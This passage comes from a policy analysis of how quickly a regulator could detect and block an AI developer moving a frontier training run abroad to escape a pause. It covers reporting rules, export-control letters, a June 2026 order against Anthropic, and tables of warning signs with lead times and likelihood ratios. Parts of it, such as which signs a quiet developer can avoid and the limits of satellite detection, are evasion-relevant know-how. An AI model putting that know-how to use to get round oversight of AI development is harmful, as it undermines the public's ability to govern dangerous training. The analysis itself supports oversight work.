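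The European Union comes closest to requiring advance notice. Under its AI Act, a developer that offers models in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the run in the earlier example. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so they usually know this before training starts. Splitting a run into stages wouldn't avoid the duty. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, the Act counts all the computing used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

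A developer could delay the notice by claiming it didn't know the model would cross the threshold until it did. On 100,000 H100s, the example run would pass 10^25 operations on its third day, so a notice two weeks later would reach Brussels on about day 17 of 29. The notice is also about the model's size, not where the chips are, and the Commission has no duty to pass it to Washington. A developer that didn't plan to offer the model in Europe wouldn't have to send one.

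California's frontier AI law requires incident reports. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers publish their reports on new models at release, which can be months after training. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires a developer to announce a training run or say where it will happen.

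A proposed federal rule would have helped much more. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. They would also have had to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. The proposal rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on taking office, and Commerce never adopted it.

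Under that rule, a developer that planned a run at least six months ahead would have reported it three to six months before it began. A regulator that needed three months to respond would usually have had just enough time. But a developer that decided in May to rent a cluster in June could have started before its next report was due. A foreign subsidiary might not have had to report at all, because the proposal covered companies organised under US law and their foreign branches.

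In January 2024, Commerce had separately proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a summary based on a March 2025 copy. No final version appears to have followed.

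The cloud rule could have exposed a nominally independent foreign company that rented computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to escape an order at home. It would not have covered an American developer renting in its own name, or anyone renting from a foreign provider.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reveal a foreign run in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice for large models | In force | Possibly, but to the European Commission and without the location |
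| California's frontier AI law | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No |
| US quarterly reports on planned runs | Proposed in 2024, never adopted | Yes, if an American company planned the run early enough |
| US checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never adopted | Only if a foreign company rented from an American provider |

An American regulator therefore has no reporting rule that would reliably reveal a relocated run before it starts.

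### Powers to stop a move

The US government is much better equipped to block a move offshore than to learn of one. The president can require export licenses for more goods and destinations without asking Congress, although this has little effect on chips already abroad.

Model weights are currently easier to export than chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration added them to the export control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but Commerce told its staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Without that control, a developer can usually copy its weights to a cluster in a friendly country without a licence.

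Commerce can still require a single company to get a licence for a named export by sending it an is-informed letter. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The letters are confidential. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing a broader public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

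Neither kind of export control easily reaches a developer that rents a foreign cluster and starts a new run there. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might, because it lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Redwood Research points out that a company leaving without its chips would still almost certainly have to deal with foreign entities. Paying rent to a foreign cluster owner would be a transaction of this kind.

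The emergency law bars controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury office that administers sanctions has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A developer might argue that model weights are informational materials, but it would have a much harder time making that argument about rent payments of $125 million a month.

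### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 Commerce used an is-informed letter against Anthropic, about a day after officials heard of a problem with one of its models. Although Anthropic was not moving training abroad, the case shows how quickly the department can respond.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations. Amazon's researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's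 Fable* (2026).

| Date and Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon reports the weakness to the administration |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Commerce's letter |
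| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, but by both accounts it was less than a day. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a security threat. The official quoted by Axios described hours of discussion that morning.

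Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the letter's order took effect immediately. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter, but Axios reports that the deadline was set in the 1 p.m. call, more than four hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic took both models offline about four hours and 40 minutes after receiving the letter.

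Commerce required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce's stated reason was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models.

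Removing the order took much longer than imposing it. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement.

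If R is one day, or about 0.03 months, most of the lead time survives. For the earlier lease, signed and discovered four weeks before the run, W was −2 months with a three-month response. With the June response it would be

W = 1 − 0 − 0.03 = 0.97 months.

One day is close to the minimum, though, and officials had a head start. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, and the administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. Officials also had a report about a product that anyone could test. If a developer leased a cluster abroad, they would first have to work out what the cluster was for.

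A letter meant to stop a relocation would also need different wording. Commerce named two models in its June order. A commenter on *The Once and Future Fable*, a blog post critical of the order, pointed out that a company could modify a model slightly and rename it. A half-trained model may not have a public name, so officials would have to describe the code, checkpoints or chips that the developer must not send abroad.

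However, such a letter would probably be easier to defend legally than the June one. The most doubtful part of the June order was treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights themselves, and a developer that copies a checkpoint to a foreign cluster is plainly sending something abroad.

### Trump's threat to tax foreign data centres

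On 20 November 2026, Trump told reporters that American companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take the data centres (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He said he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

*Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump didn't explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start. He didn't name a legal authority either, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). He said companies could still build abroad if they paid, but also that his administration would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland. No order, bill or detailed proposal appears to have followed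 by early December.

A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Emergency powers look like a poor substitute for legislation. Redwood Research distinguishes taxes from absolute restrictions in its discussion of the recent court ruling against Trump's tariffs. If that distinction holds, the president could block a foreign project more easily than tax it.

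The threat was about building, so it might not affect a developer that rents from a foreign landlord, and it could even make renting more attractive. It is better evidence of Trump's attitude than of any new power, and that attitude has changed. Eighteen months earlier, he helped unveil the campus near Abu Dhabi where OpenAI is a partner.

### Why a departure might fail

Redwood Research argues that a frontier company almost certainly couldn't leave the United States against the government's wishes. It compares the likely reaction to the shock that would follow if the arms maker Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. The departure would lead the news for weeks, officials would fear that other companies might follow, and the president would face pressure to act at once.

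Redwood's argument assumes that the company wants to escape American control and would therefore have to move too much to keep the plan secret. Any landlord, bank or freight company that helped with an illegal move would also be breaking the law, so the company would have to do most of the work alone, which would make it easier to catch.

The company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood Research thinks it would then fall behind its competitors unless it already had a very large lead. It would need new chips, and the US government could threaten to cut off manufacturers from American equipment and software if they supplied them. Banks that do business in the United States, including nearly every large international bank, would also have to refuse the company as a customer. If the company took its model files illegally, the government could notice when a powerful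 model appeared abroad without a long training run, and arrest the executives responsible.

Moving to an allied country wouldn't necessarily protect a developer. The United States has used the threat of sanctions to make European companies comply with its measures against Iran, and has pressed allies to restrict chip sales to China. Redwood Research expects the United States to treat a departing AI company similarly, perhaps by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular American services to limit the diplomatic damage.

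But a developer that moves a single training run may only want three months on a foreign cluster before anyone objects, rather than a permanent escape from American control.

#### Gradual growth and assets already abroad

A developer could build up foreign capacity over several years without announcing a departure. Redwood Research expects such a build-up to provoke a substantial backlash from the government. So far the record is mixed. American cloud companies have built data centres abroad for years with little opposition. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made some companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but the government abandoned it. In March 2026 Commerce also withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*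 (2026).

Export controls are much weaker once the chips are abroad. American law can still restrict their resale or transfer, but a developer that switches rented chips from serving customers to training may not be transferring anything. The model's weights may already be abroad as well. The government would then have to act through the developer's money, its American staff or any files it still needed to send.

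Those are strong forms of pressure, and gradual growth doesn't remove them. A company with a tenth of its chips in Malaysia still has its executives, investors and main business in the United States. The government could threaten all of these to make the company stop a foreign run, but it would first have to learn of the run.

#### Court challenges

The June order drew legal objections almost immediately. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". It departed from Commerce's long-standing view that remote computing is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to a bill, which the House passed in January, that would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that Congress didn't think the department already had that power.

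There is also a free-speech objection. In the 1990s, EFF, a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code is protected speech. That precedent protects people who want to publish software, so it seems less useful to a developer secretly copying an unpublished model to its own foreign cluster.

The June order ended when Commerce withdrew the controls after talks with Anthropic, not through the courts. A customer with employees in Canada had sued a week earlier, on 23 June. *The Once and Future Fable* guesses that Anthropic would probably have won if a judge had considered the merits, but that suing would mostly have ended its chances of a political settlement. Anthropic obeyed the order while publicly disagreeing with it.

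A developer planning to leave might be more willing to sue over a regulator's order, since it would have less of a relationship with the government to protect. It might even win a quick temporary ruling against the order, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon's supply-chain label. But an order that lasted only a few weeks could still disrupt a run that depended on a fixed date, and if officials used that time to gather evidence, a second order would be easier to defend in court.

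#### Political will

Redwood Research expects the White House, Congress and the public to support blocking a departure. The Trump administration has called American dominance in AI a national security imperative, and the Biden administration also wanted to keep critical technology in the country. Redwood argues that policy on chip sales is looser because exports bring profits to American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits elsewhere, a view consistent with Trump's tax threat.

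However, the reason for the move may matter more than Redwood allows. Most of these powers belong to the president, but Congress might have imposed the pause that the developer wants to escape. A president who disliked the pause could decline to enforce it abroad, especially if enforcing it seemed likely to let Chinese developers catch up. The developer would then need only one sympathetic administration, perhaps only until the training run ended.

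The government's willingness to act can also depend on which company is leaving. In June the administration imposed controls on Anthropic and told reporters that it didn't see other companies' models as the same kind of threat. Anthropic found in tests that several of those models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. A company on better terms with the White House might have more time before the government acts.

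The US government could almost certainly stop a frontier company from leaving, and could probably stop a single relocated run if it discovered the run in time. It is much less certain that officials would discover the run or agree to treat it as a departure.

### The cost of a false alarm

Acting fast can do harm if the suspicion is wrong, and the June order shows how widely that harm can spread. Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and businesses that had built products on it lost access without warning. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Some effects outlasted the order. To settle the dispute, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests, as it acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5*.

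An order against a suspected relocation could be narrower, barring the developer only from using a new foreign cluster while officials investigated. At SpaceX's rate, renting a cluster large enough for the three-month run would cost up to $125 million a month, so an 18-day hold would waste up to about $75 million.

Most such holds would be mistakes. In the earlier example, about 20 developers with innocent reasons signed a large foreign training contract for each one preparing a move, so holding every contract would waste

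20 × $75 million = $1.5 billion in rent for each real move.

A general rule follows from the same reasoning. If p is the estimated chance that the developer is preparing a move, a hold is worthwhile when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

With these figures, p is 4.8%, so preventing the run would have to be worth at least $1.5 billion. Somebody who believes the run could lead to a catastrophe would easily value preventing it that highly, while somebody who sees the pause as a mistake would see no value in it. The calculation counts only rent, and the damage to customers and to relations with the host country could be larger.

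False alarms might also drive developers offshore. A developer that loses $75 million to a mistaken order has a new reason to leave and to tell officials less in future. One commenter on *The Once and Future Fable* feared that the June order would push AI companies into "shadow development". Another replied that companies had always had this incentive and had chosen to be open anyway. There is little evidence yet to settle the disagreement, but a regulator that depends on companies answering its questions should worry about the risk.

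Asking the developer about the contract is a much smaller step than ordering a hold, but it warns a developer that is preparing to leave. In June, more than four hours passed between the government's ultimatum and its letter. A developer with a 10-gigabit link could have sent a 14-terabyte checkpoint abroad in about three hours. If officials suspect that an unfinished model is about to leave the country, they should have the letter ready before they call the developer.

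## How much warning would a regulator have in all?

The table lists the earlier estimates from the longest lead time to the shortest, followed by four signs with no dependable lead time. In the last column, "measured" means that somebody timed real projects, "part measured" means that real cases or legal deadlines cover some of the period, and "judged" means an informed guess. The confidence rating applies to the lead time. The base rates, which cover one year, are all guesses because nobody has counted how often developers with no plan to leave show each sign.

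| Sign | Lead time (T) | Usual detection delay (D) | Base rate | Who sees it first | Basis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land deal or power request abroad | 1–4 years | Months, if confidential | Over 50% | Landowner, power company | Part measured; medium |
| Ground clearing for a new site | 12–24 months | Weeks at a known site; months elsewhere | 30–50% | Anyone with satellite images | Measured; high |
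| Large chip order for a foreign site | 6–12 months | Months, unless the chipmaker reports it | Over 50% | Chipmaker | Part measured; medium |
| Proposal to move a listed parent company | 3–9 months | Days | Under 1% | Board, then everyone | Judged; medium |
| Licence application for chips in use at home | 4–6 months | Near zero for BIS | About 1% | BIS | Part measured; medium |
| Licence application for new chips | 4–6 months | Near zero for BIS | 30–50% | BIS | Part measured; medium |
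| Finished roof | About 5 months | Weeks at a known site | 30–50% | Anyone with satellite images | Measured; medium |
| Advertisements for on-site training engineers | 3–6 months | Days to weeks | 10–20% | Anyone | Judged; low |
| Insider's report | Up to 6 months | Days to never | About 5% | Employees | Judged; low |
| Rights to models or code moved abroad | 1–6 months | 4–21 months | 10–20% | Directors, lawyers, auditors | Judged; low |
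| Report of major closures at home | 1–6 months | Four business days | 5–10% | Everyone | Judged; low |
| Rapid conversion of a building | About 4 months | Weeks to months | 5–10% | Power company, local officials | Measured once; medium |
| Negotiation for a running cluster | 2–4 months | Months or never | Over 50% | Both companies and their lawyers | Judged; low |
| Order for a dedicated data line | 1–4 months | Months or never | Over 50% | Network operator | Judged; low |
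| Many current chips shut down and packed | 5–16 weeks | Weeks to months; days if the chips report their location | About 5% | Building's owner | Part measured; medium |
| Export filing for thousands of used chips | 4–14 weeks | Hours to weeks | About 1% | Customs, BIS | Part measured; medium |
| New chips shipped from the factory | 4–14 weeks | Days to 5 weeks | Over 50% | Chipmaker, Taiwanese customs | Part measured; medium |
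| Unusual total in US trade statistics | 4–14 weeks | 5–9 weeks | 10–20% | Anyone | Part measured; medium |
| New foreign subsidiary | 0–3 months | Days to 14 months | About 75% | Foreign register | Judged; medium |
| Large cash transfer abroad | 0–3 months | Up to 5 months | 30–50% | Bank | Judged; low |
| Training data or environments sent abroad | 1 week–3 months | Months or never | 30–50% | Developer's security team | Part measured; low |
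| Cooling units installed | 1–2 months | Weeks at a known site | 30–50% | Anyone with sharp satellite images | Part measured; low |
| Several members of a training team move | 2–8 weeks | Weeks to months | Under 5% | Colleagues, destination's visa office | Judged; low |
| Lease of a running cluster, any purpose | 1–8 weeks | Days to months | 30–50% | Landlord | Part measured; medium |
| Lease with terms that point to training | 1–8 weeks | Weeks to months | About 10% | Landlord | Part measured; medium |
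| The same lease, plus capacity cancelled at home | 1–8 weeks | Weeks to months | Under 1% | Both landlords | Part measured; medium |
| Rented foreign chips switched to training | Days to weeks | Often after the run starts | 5–10% | Developer's staff | Judged; medium |
| Optimizer state sent over a network | Hours to 1 week | Months or never | About 5%, probably rising | Developer's security team | Part measured; high |
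| Checkpoint carried on drives | 1 day–1 week | Usually after the run starts | Under 1% | Developer's staff | Part measured; medium |
| Switch to a site that already has a checkpoint | Hours to days | Usually after the run starts | Under 5% | Developer's staff | Judged; medium |
| Foreign sales hiring or a larger office | None dependable | Days to weeks | Over 90% | Anyone | Judged; high |
| Weights sent abroad | None dependable | Days, if advertised | Over 75% | Developer's security team | Judged; high |
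| Foreign government's offer | None dependable | Weeks, if it leaks | Over 50% in a public dispute | Officials abroad | Judged; medium |
| Public threat to leave | None dependable | None | 20–30% when a strict rule is pending | Everyone | Judged; medium |

Ten of these signs have a base rate of about 5% or less. Only two of the ten reliably appear at least three months before the training run: a licence application for chips in use at home and a proposal to move a listed parent company. A developer that rents a foreign cluster doesn't need to take either step.

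In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year and building a data centre takes one to two years. It expected renting to work only for hundreds or low thousands of chips, enough for a run of about 10^24 operations, a hundredth the size of the earlier example. Anthropic has since rented more than 220,000 chips in one deal. A frontier developer that once had to buy or build may now be able to rent, so the warning a regulator can count on has probably fallen from months to weeks.

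### Renting a cluster

Suppose a developer signs a lease for a running foreign cluster 45 days before its training run. That allows about 30 days for the landlord to hand over the chips, as at Colossus 1, and 15 days to test them and load the files. Suppose also that the regulator needs 14 days to question the developer and issue an order. If it learns of the lease after 4 days, it has almost four weeks to spare:

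W = 45 − 4 − 14 = 27 days

If it learns after 30 days, it has almost nothing:

W = 45 − 30 − 14 = 1 day

A delay as short as four days would probably require a law that made the developer or landlord report the lease, and a delay of 30 days would require a prompt leak. Company filings can take much longer. Anthropic's chip agreement with Broadcom became public after 209 days. With that delay, W would be −178 days, and a three-month run would have ended about three months before the order.

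Detection delay matters most on this route. If the delay averages 209 days and varies at random, as in the earlier formula, the regulator has a 14% chance of finding out in time to respond. Cutting the response time from 14 days to one raises that chance only to 19%, while cutting the average delay to 30 days and keeping the response time at 14 raises it to 64%.

### Shipping chips

A developer that needs an export licence has to apply about 120 days before the run. If BIS reads the application within a day and decides to block it in another,

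W = 120 − 1 − 1 = 118 days.

BIS could take much longer without losing control, since a slow decision also delays the shipment.

If the chips don't need a licence, the first export filing might come 70 days before the run. A regulator that notices it after a week and responds in 14 days has

W = 70 − 7 − 14 = 49 days.

By then, all the chips for the example run may already be abroad. The regulator would then have 49 days to stop the run by putting pressure on the developer's money and staff, which is harder than keeping the chips at home. Whether the chips need a licence therefore matters more on this route than a few weeks' difference in T, D or R.

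### Building a site

For a new site, ground clearing might begin 15 months before the run. At Ajman, five months passed between the first images of the construction yards and the announcement that explained them. With that delay and a two-month response,

W = 15 − 5 − 2 = 8 months.

A good tip could cut the delay to three months and leave ten.

Lead time matters most because it varies so much. Converting an existing building as fast as xAI did would take about four months, so a regulator that needed one month to find the site and two to respond would have only one month left. The regulator also has to measure lead time to the opening of the first building. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater data centre to start operating in March 2026, 18 months before the whole site would be finished.

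A developer is unlikely to build a site for one training run. At the typical cost Epoch AI gives, about $30 billion per gigawatt, a 40-megawatt site would cost around $1.2 billion, three times the rent in the three-month example. A new foreign site is therefore more likely to be part of a long-term plan, which may have nothing to do with leaving.

### How quickly the regulator must respond

A regulator has the lead time minus the detection delay to put a response into effect before the run. The table compares that time with responses that take one day, two weeks and six months.

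| Route and source of the warning | Slowest response that works | W if R is 1 day | W if R is 14 days | W if R is 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease, reported after 4 days | 41 days | 40 | 27 | −139 |
| Lease, leaked after 30 days | 15 days | 14 | 1 | −165 |
| Lease, in a company filing after 209 days | None | −165 | −178 | −344 |
| Chips that need a licence | 119 days, or longer if BIS withholds approval | 118 | 105 | −61 if BIS approves the export meanwhile |
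| Chips that don't need a licence | 63 days | 62 | 49 | −117 |
| New site | 300 days | 299 | 286 | 120 |
| Converted building, found after 30 days | 92 days | 91 | 78 | −88 |

The US government took about a day to act against Anthropic in June 2026. At that speed, it could respond in time to every sign except a lease it discovered in a company filing. Beijing took 109 days to block the Manus deal after announcing its review. That would be fast enough for a new site or chips awaiting a licence, but too slow for the other signs. A regulator that needs six months would get enough warning only from a new site, unless it can withhold a licence.

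The order also has to stay in force. The June controls lasted 18 days, and a developer could wait that long and still complete its run. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that their removal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Officials might face the same difficulty if they held back one developer while its foreign rivals kept training.

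### If the developer tries to be quiet

A developer that wants to escape notice can postpone or avoid many of the signs in the table. The signs most likely to remain are those that people outside its control can see, such as a building site, a licence application or a landlord's knowledge of its tenant.

Secrecy can turn a sign of a move into evidence against one. Suppose 40% of developers openly preparing a move advertise for training engineers at a foreign site, compared with 15% of developers that are staying. An advertisement has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 for an open move. But if only 10% of developers preparing a move secretly advertise, the ratio for a secret move is 0.7, so an advertisement is slight evidence against a secret move.

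Developers have little reason to hide foreign training plans while those plans are legal, but a pause would give them one. A regulator would therefore probably get fuller answers about foreign clusters, contracts and backups if it asked before a pause became likely.

#### Physically large signs

Koopmanschap and Barten write that the physical signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller. At around 10 megawatts, its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. At about 1 megawatt, the equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

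A new building for the 40-megawatt cluster in the earlier example would therefore probably be visible in satellite images. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts already existed worldwide. If the developer rents one of them, the images may show no change.

The amount of warning also depends on the scale of the move. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would use about half of France's generating capacity. Nobody could overlook an industry moving there on that scale. The 40-megawatt run would be easier to miss because it would use less than 0.1% of France's capacity.

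#### Private signs

A home regulator may be able to demand to see contracts and checkpoints, which satellites can't photograph. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, whereas many of the technical methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart were writing mainly about rival states, which would have to negotiate for that access, but a government can require it by law from companies at home.

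Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because advances in training methods could let many smaller sites work as one. Koopmanschap and Barten find that chip tracking still works as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, while searching for hidden sites becomes impractical. Neither method would detect a new tenant at a known cluster.

A lease can show who will use a cluster and what for, if the regulator can read it. When a developer rents its clusters, a legal duty to report large foreign leases would therefore help the regulator more than better satellites would. It could cut the detection delay from months to days.

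### Developers that already train abroad

Many of the signs are weak evidence because ordinary growth produces them too. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that some of its new capacity would be outside the United States, including more inference capacity in Asia and Europe through Amazon. It said that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need local infrastructure to comply with their own rules. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. If it spent 5% of the $567 billion abroad, the roughly $28 billion would pay for 70 rentals like the one in the earlier example.

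Most of that spending might have nothing to do with training. But suppose foreign training also becomes more common, and 30% of developers with no plan to leave sign a large foreign training contract in a given year, up from 10%. If half of those preparing a move still sign one, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.7. A contract would then raise a starting estimate of 1% to only 1.7%, instead of 4.8%.

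The Chinese developers that rent clusters in Southeast Asia are already in this position. If Alibaba or ByteDance moved another training run to a data center operator it already rented from, Beijing might see no new subsidiary, contract or data line.

A company may also build a foreign base without having decided to use it. After Manus moved, KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* suggested that other Chinese start-ups might set up overseas headquarters or split their operations to keep their options open. Individual staff moves are just as ambiguous. A commenter on Redwood Research's article pointed out that companies in allied countries, such as the French developer Mistral, already hire American labs' staff and buy American chips without objection from Washington. Redwood replied that people can probably leave, but not with the company's intellectual property. Staff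 moves are therefore more worrying when model files go to the same place.

A developer that already trains abroad might need only 14 days to move its next run there. If the regulator also needs 14 days to respond, it has no time to spare (W is zero), even if it learns of the decision immediately. If it can respond in one day, it has at most 13 days to spare. Building the overseas site would have given the regulator a long warning, but that warning ended when the site opened.

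A regulator could instead keep a current estimate of how soon each developer could start a large run abroad, much as arms-control negotiators use breakout time. The estimate might be more than a year for a developer that would have to build a cluster, 45 days for one that could rent a cluster, and two weeks for one already using a suitable cluster. When the estimate drops, the regulator can start asking for notice of large runs or prepare an order in advance, even if it doesn't know whether the developer intends to leave.

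### Evidence for an inquiry or an order

The earlier rule for weighing a false alarm can be rearranged to give the lowest probability at which an order is worthwhile. If C is the cost of a false alarm and H is the harm that the order would prevent, that probability is

p = C ÷ (C + H).

The 18-day hold would waste about $75 million in rent. If preventing the run is worth $200 million, the hold is justified when the chance of a relocation is above 27%. An inquiry costs much less, so a regulator can reasonably start one when that chance is around 5%, even if it puts a modest value on preventing the run.

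The table lists estimates of that chance for several combinations of signs. A starting estimate of 1% represents an ordinary year, and 10% might suit a developer with a half-finished training run when a pause takes effect. The ratios are guesses that allow for overlap between the signs.

| Signs | Combined likelihood ratio | Estimate starting from 1% | Estimate starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
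| New subsidiary, larger office and sales hiring | 1.2 | 1.2% | 12% |
| Foreign lease with training terms | 5 | 4.8% | 36% |
| The lease, plus optimizer state sent abroad | 20 | 17% | 69% |
| Thousands of current chips exported from home | 20 | 17% | 69% |
| The lease, plus similar capacity cancelled at home | 40 | 29% | 82% |
| The chip exports, plus several of the training team moving to the same country | 100 | 50% | 92% |
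| The lease and the cancellation, when the domestic site was nearly finished | 120 | 55% | 93% |

In an ordinary year, a subsidiary and a bigger sales office would justify only routine monitoring. A lease with training terms would justify asking the developer what it is for, as would exports of optimizer state or chips in use. With a 27% threshold, a temporary hold becomes reasonable when the developer also cancels similar capacity at home. The last two combinations make a stronger case. Once a pause is in force, the lease by itself could justify a hold, because the estimate starts much higher.

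Even the stronger combinations of signs can mislead a regulator. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, although it was developing seven American sites in all. OpenAI was also a partner in the campus near Abu Dhabi. A regulator that treated these as a foreign training lease and a matching cancellation would have put the chance of a relocation at 29%. That estimate uses the earlier assumption that 5% of developers with innocent foreign contracts cancel something at home. If 15% do, the estimate drops to 12%. Before ordering a hold, the regulator should check whether the developer's total capacity at home is falling.

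The regulator has to finish its inquiry within the response time. If it learns of a 45-day lease on day 30, it has 15 days left, so it needs the developer's answer within two weeks even if it can issue an order in one day. It could ask for the contract, the planned use of the chips and the location of the next large run, with a deadline of a few days. If 60% of developers preparing a move miss the deadline, compared with 10% of the others, a missed deadline raises the estimated probability that the developer is preparing a move from 4.8% to 23%.

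An order also needs a legal basis, and signs of a move may not provide one. According to Just Security, the law behind "is informed" letters covers activities that Commerce finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. In the June case, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the weakness in its model. A lease and a cancelled contract may show that a developer is moving its training, but officials would still have to explain why the model is dangerous. If they had already tested the developer's earlier models, they could prepare much of that explanation before the developer signed a lease.
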